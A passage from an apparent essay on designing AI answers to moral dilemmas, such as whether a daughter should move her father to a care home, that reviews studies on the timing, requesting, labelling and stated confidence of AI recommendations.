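The rate rose by 28 points in the first group and 15 in the second. The second group made nearly all their diagnoses before seeing any flags, so most of their 15-point rise must come from differences between the X-rays. The first group's extra 13 points are a rough estimate of how much the flag influenced diagnoses when it was visible from the start.

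The effect was weaker when more was at stake. For findings that needed immediate care, the two groups reported almost the same share of what the AI flagged (67% and 65%). For other findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. If so, the daughter might resist an opening recommendation better than someone answering an online survey about an invented father, although being more tired might make that harder.

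### Whether deciding first makes people dig in

The radiologists who decided first later revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group.

This could be healthy independence or stubbornness. On findings with a fairly clear correct diagnosis, the group that decided first was slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was right more often than the radiologists, so ignoring it almost completely was not clearly wise. Answers to moral questions can't be checked against a list of correct ones, so a designer who saw users sticking to their first answers couldn't tell from that alone whether the design was helping them.

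Ticking 33 boxes for each dog is also very different from making one decision about one's father. The radiologists had to reopen a finished X-ray to change anything, while the daughter's task isn't finished when she taps "keep him at home". But she may feel that her answer reflects what kind of daughter she is, which could make it harder to change than a diagnosis.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In one, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people who decided first followed wrong advice less often. A later one found no such benefit. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best exercise for a series of fictional characters, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Most participants had help from an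 AI that was right about 71% of the time.

One group saw the AI's recommendation immediately, with an explanation of why it was better than the choice "many people" would make. Another group chose an exercise first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs. When the AI was wrong, the first group followed it 58% of the time and the second 59%. The second group felt less competent and less autonomous.

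Buçinca and colleagues think deciding first lost its usual benefit because the AI argued against each person's own choice, which made its advice more persuasive. That is plausible, but no group decided first and then read an ordinary explanation, so the experiment can't confirm it. The result is also consistent with a modest effect of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

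If the suggestion is right, it explains why the veterinary radiologists held firm and these people did not. The radiologists saw a flag and a percentage, with no argument against what they had just decided. For the daughter, it would matter a great deal whether the recommendation responded to her choice. "You chose to keep him at home, but a care home would protect him better" rebuts her just after she has revealed her view. The designer can avoid this by finalizing the text of the recommendation before she records anything, so that she reads the same words whichever option she chose.

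### What the pathology study adds

A study shows that even experts who have made up their minds without AI can end up close to its advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the same professionals repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen.

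The experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, which suggests that they moved about halfway towards it. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The average weight was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 when the experts had only ten seconds per image.

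The 0.51 is not the weight of advice defined earlier. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that ignores the direction of movement:

> weight = distance from first to final estimate ÷ (distance from first to final + distance from final to advice)

Suppose an expert first says 30, the AI says 80, and the expert ends at 20. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.2, because she moved away from the AI's answer. This version gives 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 0.14, which looks like a small move towards it. Any change in an expert's answer therefore adds to the score, including the random variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

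A statistical model that does take direction into account gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. These weights support a substantial influence from the AI, but its size remains uncertain because no group made a second estimate without the AI. Looking at an image again could bring an expert's estimate closer to an accurate AI prediction even if she ignored the AI.

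The study also can't show whether deciding first helped, because none of the experts saw the AI's prediction before making their own estimates. After two weeks, they may have forgotten many of those estimates and so had little to defend. A user who sees the recommendation ten seconds after recording a judgement would probably still remember it. Still, the study casts doubt on the hope that forming one's own view beforehand is enough to keep an AI's advice from having much effect.

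None of these experiments varied where a recommendation appeared relative to a survey of moral views. They show that position can change people's judgements, and that deciding first sometimes makes people follow an AI less. They can't show which position would influence people most in the daughter's case. The questions about X-rays and tumour cells had correct answers, so people had good reason to move towards an accurate AI's answer. None of the experts or volunteers read competing positions before the advice. In a hybrid answer, those positions might weaken an opening recommendation or prepare the reader to question a closing one.

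### Choosing a position

The evidence conflicts on which position makes the recommendation more influential, so a designer has to choose partly on other grounds. The best reason for putting the recommendation after the survey is that the daughter then reads the case for keeping her promise before she has a recommendation to defend or dismiss. If she ends up agreeing with the AI, she has at least had the chance to do so for reasons she weighed herself. Putting the recommendation last may make it more influential, as the belief-adjustment model predicts, but if she has understood the survey, she is also better equipped to disagree.

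Putting the recommendation first suits someone who has to act at once. If a woman's father is missing and she asks whether to call the police or respect his wish to be left alone, the answer should begin with "call the police" and survey the views afterwards.

The option to decide before seeing the recommendation is worth offering when the user has time and the decision is large. She should record her judgement after reading the survey. If she records it earlier, she may commit herself before meeting the views she most needs to hear, and then read the survey as a challenge to her answer. "Not sure" has to be an option, because many people who ask about a hard choice have no judgement to record, and a forced answer would give them a position to defend that they never held.

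A recorded answer also makes the AI's influence visible, which is why *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) asked participants to choose before they saw an AI's recommendation. The record can help the daughter see that influence too. If the screen shows "not sure" beside her later choice of a care home, she can ask whether a reason changed her mind or just the AI's preference.

The design should ask users for a reason both when they accept the recommendation and when they reject it, or in neither case. Fogliato and colleagues suggest studying a design in which radiologists would write down their reasons for rejecting the AI's view on some critical findings. But extra work can discourage people from disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged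 engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. If the daughter has to write a paragraph to keep her father at home but only tap a button to accept the care home, the design steers her towards the care home.

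## Giving the recommendation only on request

A decide-first design delays the recommendation, but the daughter still sees it. An on-request design lets her read the survey, make up her mind and close the app without learning which option the AI prefers. To judge the effect, a designer has to know how many people ask for the recommendation and how much it influences them.

### Ways to wait for a request

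The simplest form is a button under the survey, labelled something like "See which option the AI would choose". The AI can also end the survey with an offer, such as "I can tell you which way I lean, if you would find that useful." Or it can stop after the survey and give its view only if the user asks a question like "What would you do?"

A button takes one tap and stays on the screen while the user thinks. An offer in words is more like conversation, but some people will accept it just because refusing feels rude. A user who asks without being prompted probably wants the answer. But some users may never ask, because an AI that has just set out three views without choosing one may seem unwilling to choose.

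The AI could also hold its view back until she has said what matters to her. It might ask, "What worries you most about breaking the promise?" Her reply could bring out something useful, such as that her father's mother was miserable in a home. But the designer has to decide whether the reply can change the recommendation. If it can, the AI has the artificial moral advisor's problem of depending on priorities she hasn't yet worked out. If it can't, the AI is asking only to make her think, and it should tell her so.

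### When the first message already asks

The daughter asked whether to break her promise. Many people would just write "What should I do?", and it is unclear whether that already counts as a request for the AI's recommendation.

A user who asks "What would you do?" or says "Just tell me" is asking for the AI's view, so the AI should give the survey and the labelled recommendation together straight away. If it gives only the survey and a button for requesting the recommendation, she has to ask twice, as if she hadn't meant it the first time.

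"What should I do?" is more ambiguous. The daughter would be asking it before she had read the survey, perhaps without knowing that thoughtful people disagree about promises like hers, and once she knows, she may prefer to decide by herself. She can't unread a recommendation she didn't want, but if the AI replies with the survey and offers a recommendation, she can get one with a single tap. That seems a good reason to start with the survey and the offer, provided the AI gives its view as soon as she accepts and doesn't ask whether she is sure. The reasoning doesn't apply in an emergency, when even that short delay is too long.

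A request probably shouldn't carry over to new questions either. If she asks for the AI's view of the promise, and three months later asks about locking her father's door at night, the AI should ask again whether she wants its view.

### Advice behind a button

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a button for requesting AI advice on a factual task. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different one.

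Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click "See AI's suggestion", or choose an answer before the suggestion appeared, or wait 30 seconds for it. This is how people did at picking the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| Design | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
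| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Button, decide-first or wait (combined) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The improvement was smaller when people had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. By that measure, they followed a wrong AI 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, how well people did didn't differ significantly between the three designs.

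The 48% is an average over the button, the wait and deciding first. The three designs did not differ significantly, but only about 45 people tried each one, so the button could have been much better or worse than the others. The experiment is therefore evidence for making people do something before they see advice, but only weak evidence for a button in particular.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which people were best at rejecting wrong AI advice in the designs they liked and trusted least. They infer this from correlations between people's ratings and their performance. On average, people wanted to use the three designs only slightly less than immediate advice (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and that difference could be due to chance.

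The designs may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it, the three designs cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate went from 50% to 37%, a fall that was not statistically significant. They worry that such designs widen the gap between the two groups. The results only weakly support this, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't show that the falls differ. Surprisingly, the people who enjoy effortful thinking followed wrong suggestions more often than the rest when the designs weren't used.

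One reason to have a button for requesting the recommendation is that people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, especially when it contradicts what they already think. But that means a recommendation they have asked for may influence them more, which should concern a designer who is worried about anchoring.

### One click away or shown at once

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a report by the research company Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), describes a larger and more recent trial that used a real chatbot. In it, 3,793 adults in the UK and US answered questions designed to provoke well-known errors of judgement. One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with Pip, an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering, although BIT calls this group "Shown LLM".

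The table gives the size of three errors in percentage points, taken from BIT's statistical analysis.

| Error | No AI | One click away | Had to consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse venue because of money already spent on it | 29 | 23 | 16 |
| Abandoning the better of two routes after one bad journey | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Turning away from the cheapest subscription once a pointless third option appears | 10 | 18 | 30 |

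Pip reduced the first two errors and made the last one worse. In BIT's own tests of that question, Pip sometimes pointed out that the third option pushes people toward the most expensive one, then recommended the most expensive one. In each row, putting the AI one click away had about a quarter to a half of the effect of making people consult it. For the click group, only the effect on subscriptions was clearly more than chance.

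These comparisons are less reliable than you would expect from the sample size, because dropout rates differed greatly between the groups. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those who could click and 70% of those who had to send a message. BIT calculated that if the people who left were as different as possible from those who stayed, several of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

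BIT also included the trolley problem. Without AI, people approved of diverting the train far more often than of pushing a man off the bridge, with a gap of about 71 points. The gap was 66 points with Pip one click away and 67 when people had to consult it, and neither differed significantly from the gap without AI. These results don't rule out an influence on moral judgements, because BIT didn't control what Pip recommended. Pip's advice may have pulled people in different directions or avoided taking a side.

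The gap did shrink, to about 56 points, in a fourth group, whose members had to consult a version of Pip that BIT had instructed to ask questions and not give answers. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice how alike the two cases are. More than a third of this group dropped out, so the size of the effect is doubtful, but the result is a reminder that an AI can shift moral judgements without recommending anything. A designer who puts the recommendation behind a button still has to consider how whatever users see first might influence them.

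### Who asks

BIT's click group would show a weaker effect, as it did, if some of its members never opened the chat, even if Pip had just as strong an influence on everyone who did.

Suppose 1,000 people read the care-home survey and mark their views on a 100-point scale. Given the chance, 400 would ask for the recommendation, and reading it would move their views 30 points toward it. The other 600 wouldn't ask, but seeing it would still move their views 10 points toward it.

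> shown to everyone: (400 × 30 + 600 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 18 points
>
> only on request: (400 × 30 + 600 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 12 points

Putting the recommendation behind a button cut the average movement by a third. The 400 people who asked for it moved exactly as far as they would have without the button, so the whole reduction comes from people who didn't ask, and the recommendation would hardly have moved them anyway. The drop is therefore not evidence that people weigh a recommendation more carefully when they have asked for it.

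The fall in the average equals the share of people who don't ask, multiplied by how far they would have moved on average. Here that is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. The fall would be larger if the easily moved people were the ones who didn't ask. With 400 askers who move 10 points and 600 others who would have moved 30, the average would drop from 22 to 4. Depending on who presses it, the button could remove most of a recommendation's influence or rather little of it.

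In this example, asking for the recommendation makes no difference to its effect. Comparing the askers' 30 points with the 18-point average for a group in which everyone saw it would wrongly suggest that asking makes advice more powerful.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, provide some evidence on who asks. In their third experiment, 336 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, always with an AI's answer in view. Two groups could also click to see another person's answer, but only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever did in the 20 reviews. Those who asked had somewhat less education and less knowledge of programming than those who never did. They may have been less sure of themselves, which would fit the invented example, but the experiment provides only this indirect evidence of it.

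The button in this experiment revealed an opinion that competed with the AI's advice, so its effects were nearly the opposite of those a hybrid answer's button might have. Lu and colleagues matched 31 people who had asked for a second opinion with similar people who had no such option. When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, the askers followed its wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and were not significantly more likely to reject its correct advice. When the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often, the askers did become significantly more likely to reject its correct advice. In a hybrid answer, the nearest equivalent would be a button that shows the best objection to the AI's recommendation.

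The matching has a weakness that any on-request study will share. Lu and colleagues could match people on age, education and a short reasoning test, but they couldn't tell which of the people without a button would have pressed it. People who ask for a second opinion may be more doubtful or more curious than their matches in ways that no questionnaire recorded.

A designer can estimate how far the recommendation moves the people who ask for it by randomly assigning others to read the survey with no button and no recommendation. If that group doesn't move on average, and the on-request group moves 12 points, then the 40% who asked moved an average of 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 points. This assumes that the offer doesn't affect people who decline it. To find out how far the recommendation would have moved people who decline it, the designer can use an invented case, ask everyone after the survey whether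 they want the AI's view, and then show it to a random half of those who say no.

### Offering reasons and no recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller would leave out the button as well. His paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what they think is right and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives an answer. In a poll during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The poll is weak evidence of what people want when they have a decision to make, and most participants in the experiments by Kassirer and colleagues preferred an adviser who made a recommendation.

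Miller calls software modelled on Prudence "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a mark on a patient's back. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. The doctor picks one to examine, a common skin cancer, and sees that the colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while the itching and uneven shape count against it. The doctor then decides which diagnosis to examine next. Miller hopes that people who see evidence about every option will be less likely to fixate on one. He intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about.

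Miller objects that delayed advice is still Bluster's advice. This objection is strongest when the software explains only its own choice. In a hybrid answer, the daughter has already read the reasons for the other options, so a button under the survey that reveals the recommendation is more like hearing from Prudence first and then being able to ask Bluster.

Miller concedes that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much each outcome should matter. This is a bigger limitation for the daughter than for a diagnosis, because weighing the outcomes is most of her problem. She can learn that a care home would keep her father safer and still not know whether that outweighs her promise. Miller also acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence, just as they often ignore explanations, and that they may like this approach less because it takes more effort.

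Two experiments tested the idea, with different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

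| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for every price, no prediction | 53% | 24% |

People without the prediction also gave better estimates of how likely each price was, and took no longer to do so. But the model's high error rate made the design look better than it would have with a more accurate model. Hiding the prediction helped people avoid about 21% of the model's mistakes but made them miss about 7% of its correct answers. If those rates held for a better model, hiding the prediction would do more harm than good when the model was right more than three-quarters of the time, even if everyone who avoided a mistake chose the right price.

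Even without seeing the model's prediction, people agreed with its mistakes 53% of the time, presumably in part because their evidence came from the same model. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw that evidence in a follow-up study chose that price. A slanted survey of moral views could mislead the daughter in the same way, even without a recommendation.

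*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports the less favourable test. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative-AI group could press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. The scores below measure how far people's estimates were from the truth, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25.

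| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence shown | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence shown | 0.201 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 |

The evaluative-AI group did worst, although differences of this size could easily be chance. The AI scored only 0.178, so it was unlikely to help people who scored 0.200 on their own. A more useful finding is that only 57 of the 91 people who had buttons to open the evidence did so in all four rounds.

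That may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen and Kornowicz made people ask for it, though the tasks, the countries and the quality of the two models also differed. For a hybrid answer, this explanation suggests putting only the recommendation behind a button. The reasons on every side should be visible without a tap, so that a daughter who doesn't press the button still reads them.

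### Asking as a choice and asking as a habit

The button lets the daughter decide whether and when to see the AI's recommendation. But she might press it because she has read the survey, is inclined to hire a night carer, and wants to know if she has missed something, or because she has only skimmed the survey and wants somebody else to decide.

The first woman may be acting wisely. Miller describes research on trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixated on one. A recommendation that contradicts her view could help her test it, if it comes with reasons.

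The second woman is ready to defer. She may be entitled to, as the old man in the stroke research was entitled to rely on his friend the professor, and her request at least shows that she agreed to hear the AI's view. But having asked doesn't give her anything to say when her father reminds her of the promise. If most people who ask are like her, an on-request design protects people who needed little protection and does little for everyone else.

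The studies above don't settle which kind of asker is more common. The income experiment is slight evidence that asking can become routine. People took longer to open the evidence for the first stranger than for the other three, and most opened both sides within a few seconds. A user who has pressed the button about her father's money, his treatment and her brother may press it again about the promise without deciding to.

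How quickly someone asks for the recommendation would give the designer some idea of whether they have read the survey. The fairer survey of the care-home question takes about half a minute to read, so someone who asks after three seconds hasn't read it. In an experiment, the designer could also run the opposite-recommendation test only on people who ask, and have them state the best reason for the option they rejected. Those who follow whichever recommendation they get and can't give that reason are probably deferring.

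Even so, an on-request design has a clear advantage, because nobody can know in advance whether the daughter will still be stuck after reading the survey. With a button, she can ask for the recommendation if she is. This works only if she notices the offer and doesn't feel judged for accepting it. "Are you sure you want my opinion?" would put some people off, and "Want the answer?" makes the survey seem like just something to get through first.

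## Labelling the recommendation and stating confidence in it

The daughter needs to recognise the recommendation as the AI's own view, whether it appears straight away or behind a button, and she may want to know how much weight to give it. The sample hybrid answer included the sentences "This is only my view" and "I am fairly confident, but not certain", both of which could be better.

### What the flag should tell the reader

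A recommendation is easier to recognise when the AI writes it in the first person, as in "I would start looking for a care home", because "I" can only mean the AI. "On balance, a care home is the better choice" is a poor label because readers could mistake it for a summary of the survey. A line break or a short heading such as "My own view" can show where the survey ends.

The word "only" in "only my view" sounds modest but gives the daughter no information. It would help her more to see which judgement makes the view the AI's own:

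> This is my own view, and many thoughtful people would not share it. I would start looking for a care home, because I put his safety ahead of the promise.

A label like "As an AI, I don't have opinions, but a care home seems best" is worse than no label, because the AI denies having a view and then gives one.

Labelling the recommendation as the AI's probably won't make it much less influential. In experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues, moral advice influenced people about as much when it was attributed to an AI as when it was attributed to a human. But these experiments varied only the named adviser, and all the participants knew they were reading advice. None of them read a recommendation blended into a survey of views, where they could mistake it for common opinion. The label is mainly meant to prevent that mistake, and whether it does is largely untested.

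The designer can easily test the label by showing a few dozen people the answer, then giving them five statements from it and asking which one is the AI's own opinion. If many pick one of the surveyed views, or think the recommendation is what most people believe, the label isn't working.

### Four things "70% confident" could mean

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means even on a factual answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about ways of showing an AI's confidence in its medical information. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

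Moral questions add further difficulties. Suppose the AI tells the daughter that it is 70% confident she should choose a care home.

A stated confidence of 70% could mean that the verdict has a 70% chance of being correct. We can check a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which she gave that figure. Nobody can check verdicts about promises in this way. And someone who thinks that such questions have no correct answer would say that the 70% isn't a chance of anything.

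A confidence of 70% could instead mean that 70% of people would agree with the recommendation. This can be checked by asking people, although the result will depend on whether they are carers, philosophers or members of the family's church. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows how to measure agreement separately from certainty. Participants made choices, such as how much money to send to someone else. The researchers then asked them how certain they were that their choice was best for them and, in a separate question, what share of participants had chosen similarly. They paid a bonus for accurate guesses about other people, but couldn't do so for the certainty question because many of the choices were partly subjective.

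A third possibility is that the AI would recommend a care home 70% of the time if someone repeatedly asked it the same question. That figure describes the AI's behaviour and may have little to do with what the daughter owes her father.

Finally, the figure could describe the balance of reasons, so that 70% means the case for a care home is stronger but the case against it is also substantial. This is probably what most people want to know, but it isn't really a percentage of anything.

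These can all differ in a single case. The figures here are invented:

| What the confidence describes | Care-home example |
|---|---|
| Chance that the verdict is correct | 60%, according to someone who believes there is a correct answer |
| People who would agree | 55 of 100 carers |
| Stability of the AI's answer | Care home in 20 of 20 runs |
| Balance of reasons | Slightly in favour of a care home |

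An AI that always puts safety first could produce this pattern, because it would make the same recommendation every time, even though people were split and the reasons on each side were about equally strong.

The chance of being correct and the balance of reasons are especially easy to confuse. The AI might be only 50% sure that a care home is better because it thinks the two options are about equally good. In that case neither choice would be much worse than the other, and the daughter might choose whichever she could live with. Or the AI might be 50% sure because it can't tell whether her father would settle in a home or be terrified there. Then one option may be far better than the other, and she should try to find out which, perhaps by arranging a week's trial stay.

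The AI can avoid the ambiguity by describing the situation in words. "I think this is a close call" and "I can't tell how he would take to a home, and a lot depends on it" are both clearer than "50%". A percentage is better suited to a prediction, such as whether he will wander again this month, if there is evidence for it.

### What a model's stated confidence tracks

The confidence rating a language model gives when asked may not match any of these meanings. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer factual questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

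The ratings predicted this later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. For the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one between 51% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless rating. A measure based on the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer did better, at 62% to 80%. Four reasoning models' confidence ratings also fitted their later choices better than they fitted the truth.

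Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence is closer to a readiness to stand by its answer than to an estimate that the answer is correct. Models also tend to overstate their certainty, which *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) calls a consolidated finding. So "85% confident" in a recommendation about a care home might mean little more than that the AI would stick with that recommendation. It might still recommend something else if the daughter worded her question differently, and somebody would have to ask it again to find out.

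### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn this into a procedure for questions that have no answer key. They ask the model to choose between two options, then test whether its choice survives various changes to the question. They call the result a reliance certificate. For the daughter, the two options might be a care home and a night carer. A second model writes the variations, and the first model answers them. The tests come in four steps:

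1. Repeat the question unchanged ten times, with the model's answers free to vary.
2. Reword it without changing the decision. The tester can swap the order of the options, ask which is worse instead of which is better, do both, or replace a word with one close in meaning.
3. Ask about eight narrower versions of the case, such as a father who no longer recognises his own house, or one whose wife still lives there.
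4. Ask about eight wider or related cases, such as any relative with dementia, or a mother who has had a stroke.

A single change of recommendation is enough to fail a step, and success at a later step can't make up for it. The results lead to one of four levels:

| Level | Where the recommendation changed | What the user still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | In a repeat or a rewording | Whether there is any basis for relying on it |
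| Conditional Warrant | In a narrower version | Which version fits her case |
| Basic Warrant | Only in a wider or related case | Whether her question goes beyond the case tested |
| Strong Warrant | Nowhere | Little, although the tests can't cover everything |

Conditional Warrant may be the most useful level for the daughter, because it comes with the details that changed the recommendation, and the AI can turn those into reversal conditions. No Warrant is harder to interpret. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model may reasonably give different answers on different runs when two options are closely matched, so the designer can't tell from the level alone whether the choice is close or the model is erratic.

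### How well the certificate works

Vardi and Sedoc checked the variations by asking 18 people to compare 24 of them with the original questions. In 23 cases, most people classified the change as intended. They also assembled 40 questions whose levels experts had set or reviewed beforehand. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the expected level on 60% of these questions, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 nano, on 30%. Guessing would get about 25%.

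They also asked 63 people to answer 100 other questions, with about 21 people answering each. People agreed with one another more on questions where a model's recommendation had received a higher level. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. For the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.15 and not statistically significant. The correlations changed little after controlling for how long people took to answer, a check on whether harder questions both divided people and lowered the recommendations' levels.

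The levels differed considerably from the models' stated confidence, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.64. When asked whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence in their choice, then changed it both when they saw the question again and when it was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but it kept that choice in every test. Adding the level to stated confidence also improved predictions of how far people agreed, significantly for five of the seven models.

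There are reasons to be cautious about using the certificate on moral questions. Vardi and Sedoc's examples concern matters like travel, hotels and energy. Agreement about which hotels are nicer is fair evidence that the recommendation is well supported, but people who agree about when to break a promise may all be making the same mistake.

Rewording a moral question for a test is also harder. "Should I break my promise?" and "Should I move him to a care home?" describe the same act, but someone who believes the promise still binds would say that only the first question includes what is wrong with it. A tester might still treat the two questions as interchangeable.

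A biased model could also score well. If it always puts safety first, it may recommend a care home in every repeat, rewording and related case, and so receive Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could do this, and suggest testing models on a wide range of questions and checking whether each gets the same level on nearly all of them. This would identify a model that is stubborn about everything, but might miss one whose recommendations vary on questions about hotels but never on questions about safety. A high level therefore shows that the AI's recommendation is steady, and the label should not present it as proof that the recommendation is right.

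### A recommendation that depends on word order

Suppose a designer asks the AI 20 times whether the daughter should choose a care home or a night carer, and it recommends a care home 19 times. When she asks how confident it is, it answers 85%. She then swaps the options, so that the night carer comes first, and asks another 20 times:

| Option named first | Care home | Night carer |
|---|---|---|
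| Care home | 19 | 1 |
| Night carer | 12 | 8 |

Chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50, so the AI's recommendation seems to depend partly on which option comes first. If the daughter mentions the night carer first, the AI's preference is hard to distinguish from chance. A designer who looked only at the total for both orders might miss this and think that 85% was about right, because the AI chose the care home in 31 of the 40 runs, or 78%.

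The recommendation shouldn't be labelled as firm, whatever confidence number the AI gives. A cautious designer would give only the survey of views. A designer who keeps the recommendation could have the AI write "I lean slightly toward a care home, but my view isn't stable", which is at least true.

This recommendation had already failed Vardi and Sedoc's rule before anyone swapped the options, because one of the first 20 runs favoured the other option. They used only ten repeats and ran each rewording once, and their rule becomes stricter with more runs. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of giving it in all ten repeats (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of giving it in all 20. With 20 runs, a designer might prefer to require at least 18 matching answers in each order, as long as she sets that threshold before seeing the results. The AI here would meet that threshold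 in one order but not the other.

Asking once in each order, as in the two-summary check suggested earlier, could easily miss the problem, because the AI would recommend a care home both times in 57% of such checks (0.95 × 0.60). A full certificate takes about 30 extra answers, so a company might run it in advance on common kinds of dilemma, but the result would then leave out whatever is particular to the daughter's case.

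### First-person and impersonal uncertainty

Experiments on factual questions show that the wording of uncertainty can change how people use advice. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI that got half of the questions wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Another group saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

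| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no uncertainty | 81% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, first-person uncertainty | 75% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal uncertainty | 78% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 78% | 65% |

First-person uncertainty significantly reduced agreement with the AI, while the effect of the impersonal wording could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first person has a stronger effect, but agreement did not differ significantly between the two wordings. In another comparison from the same study, agreement dropped more with the impersonal wording. People in the impersonal group agreed with 85% of the answers that had no uncertainty phrase and 71% of those that had one, while agreement in the first-person group fell from about 80% to 73%.

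People also seem to interpret the wordings differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. A hybrid answer can therefore use "I would start looking for a care home" to show that the recommendation is the AI's, and "it is a close question" to show that the reasons are closely balanced.

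Kim and colleagues added the uncertainty phrases at random, so the phrases carried no information, but people still responded to them. The phrases helped overall because the AI was often wrong. In the impersonal group, they raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when it was right. At those rates, adding the phrases to the answers of an AI that was right 90% of the time would lower people's accuracy by about 9 points.

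People who saw first-person uncertainty were also less willing to use the system than those who saw the impersonal wording or no uncertainty. A company that tracks how many users return may therefore be tempted to make its chatbot sound more certain.

### Confidence, length and what people do with them

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely an AI's answers to general-knowledge and exam questions were to be correct. People gave higher estimates when the AI said "I am somewhat sure" than when it said "I am not sure", and higher still when it said "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI gives 40 words to each view it surveys and 120 to its own recommendation, the extra length may unintentionally signal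 confidence in the recommendation.

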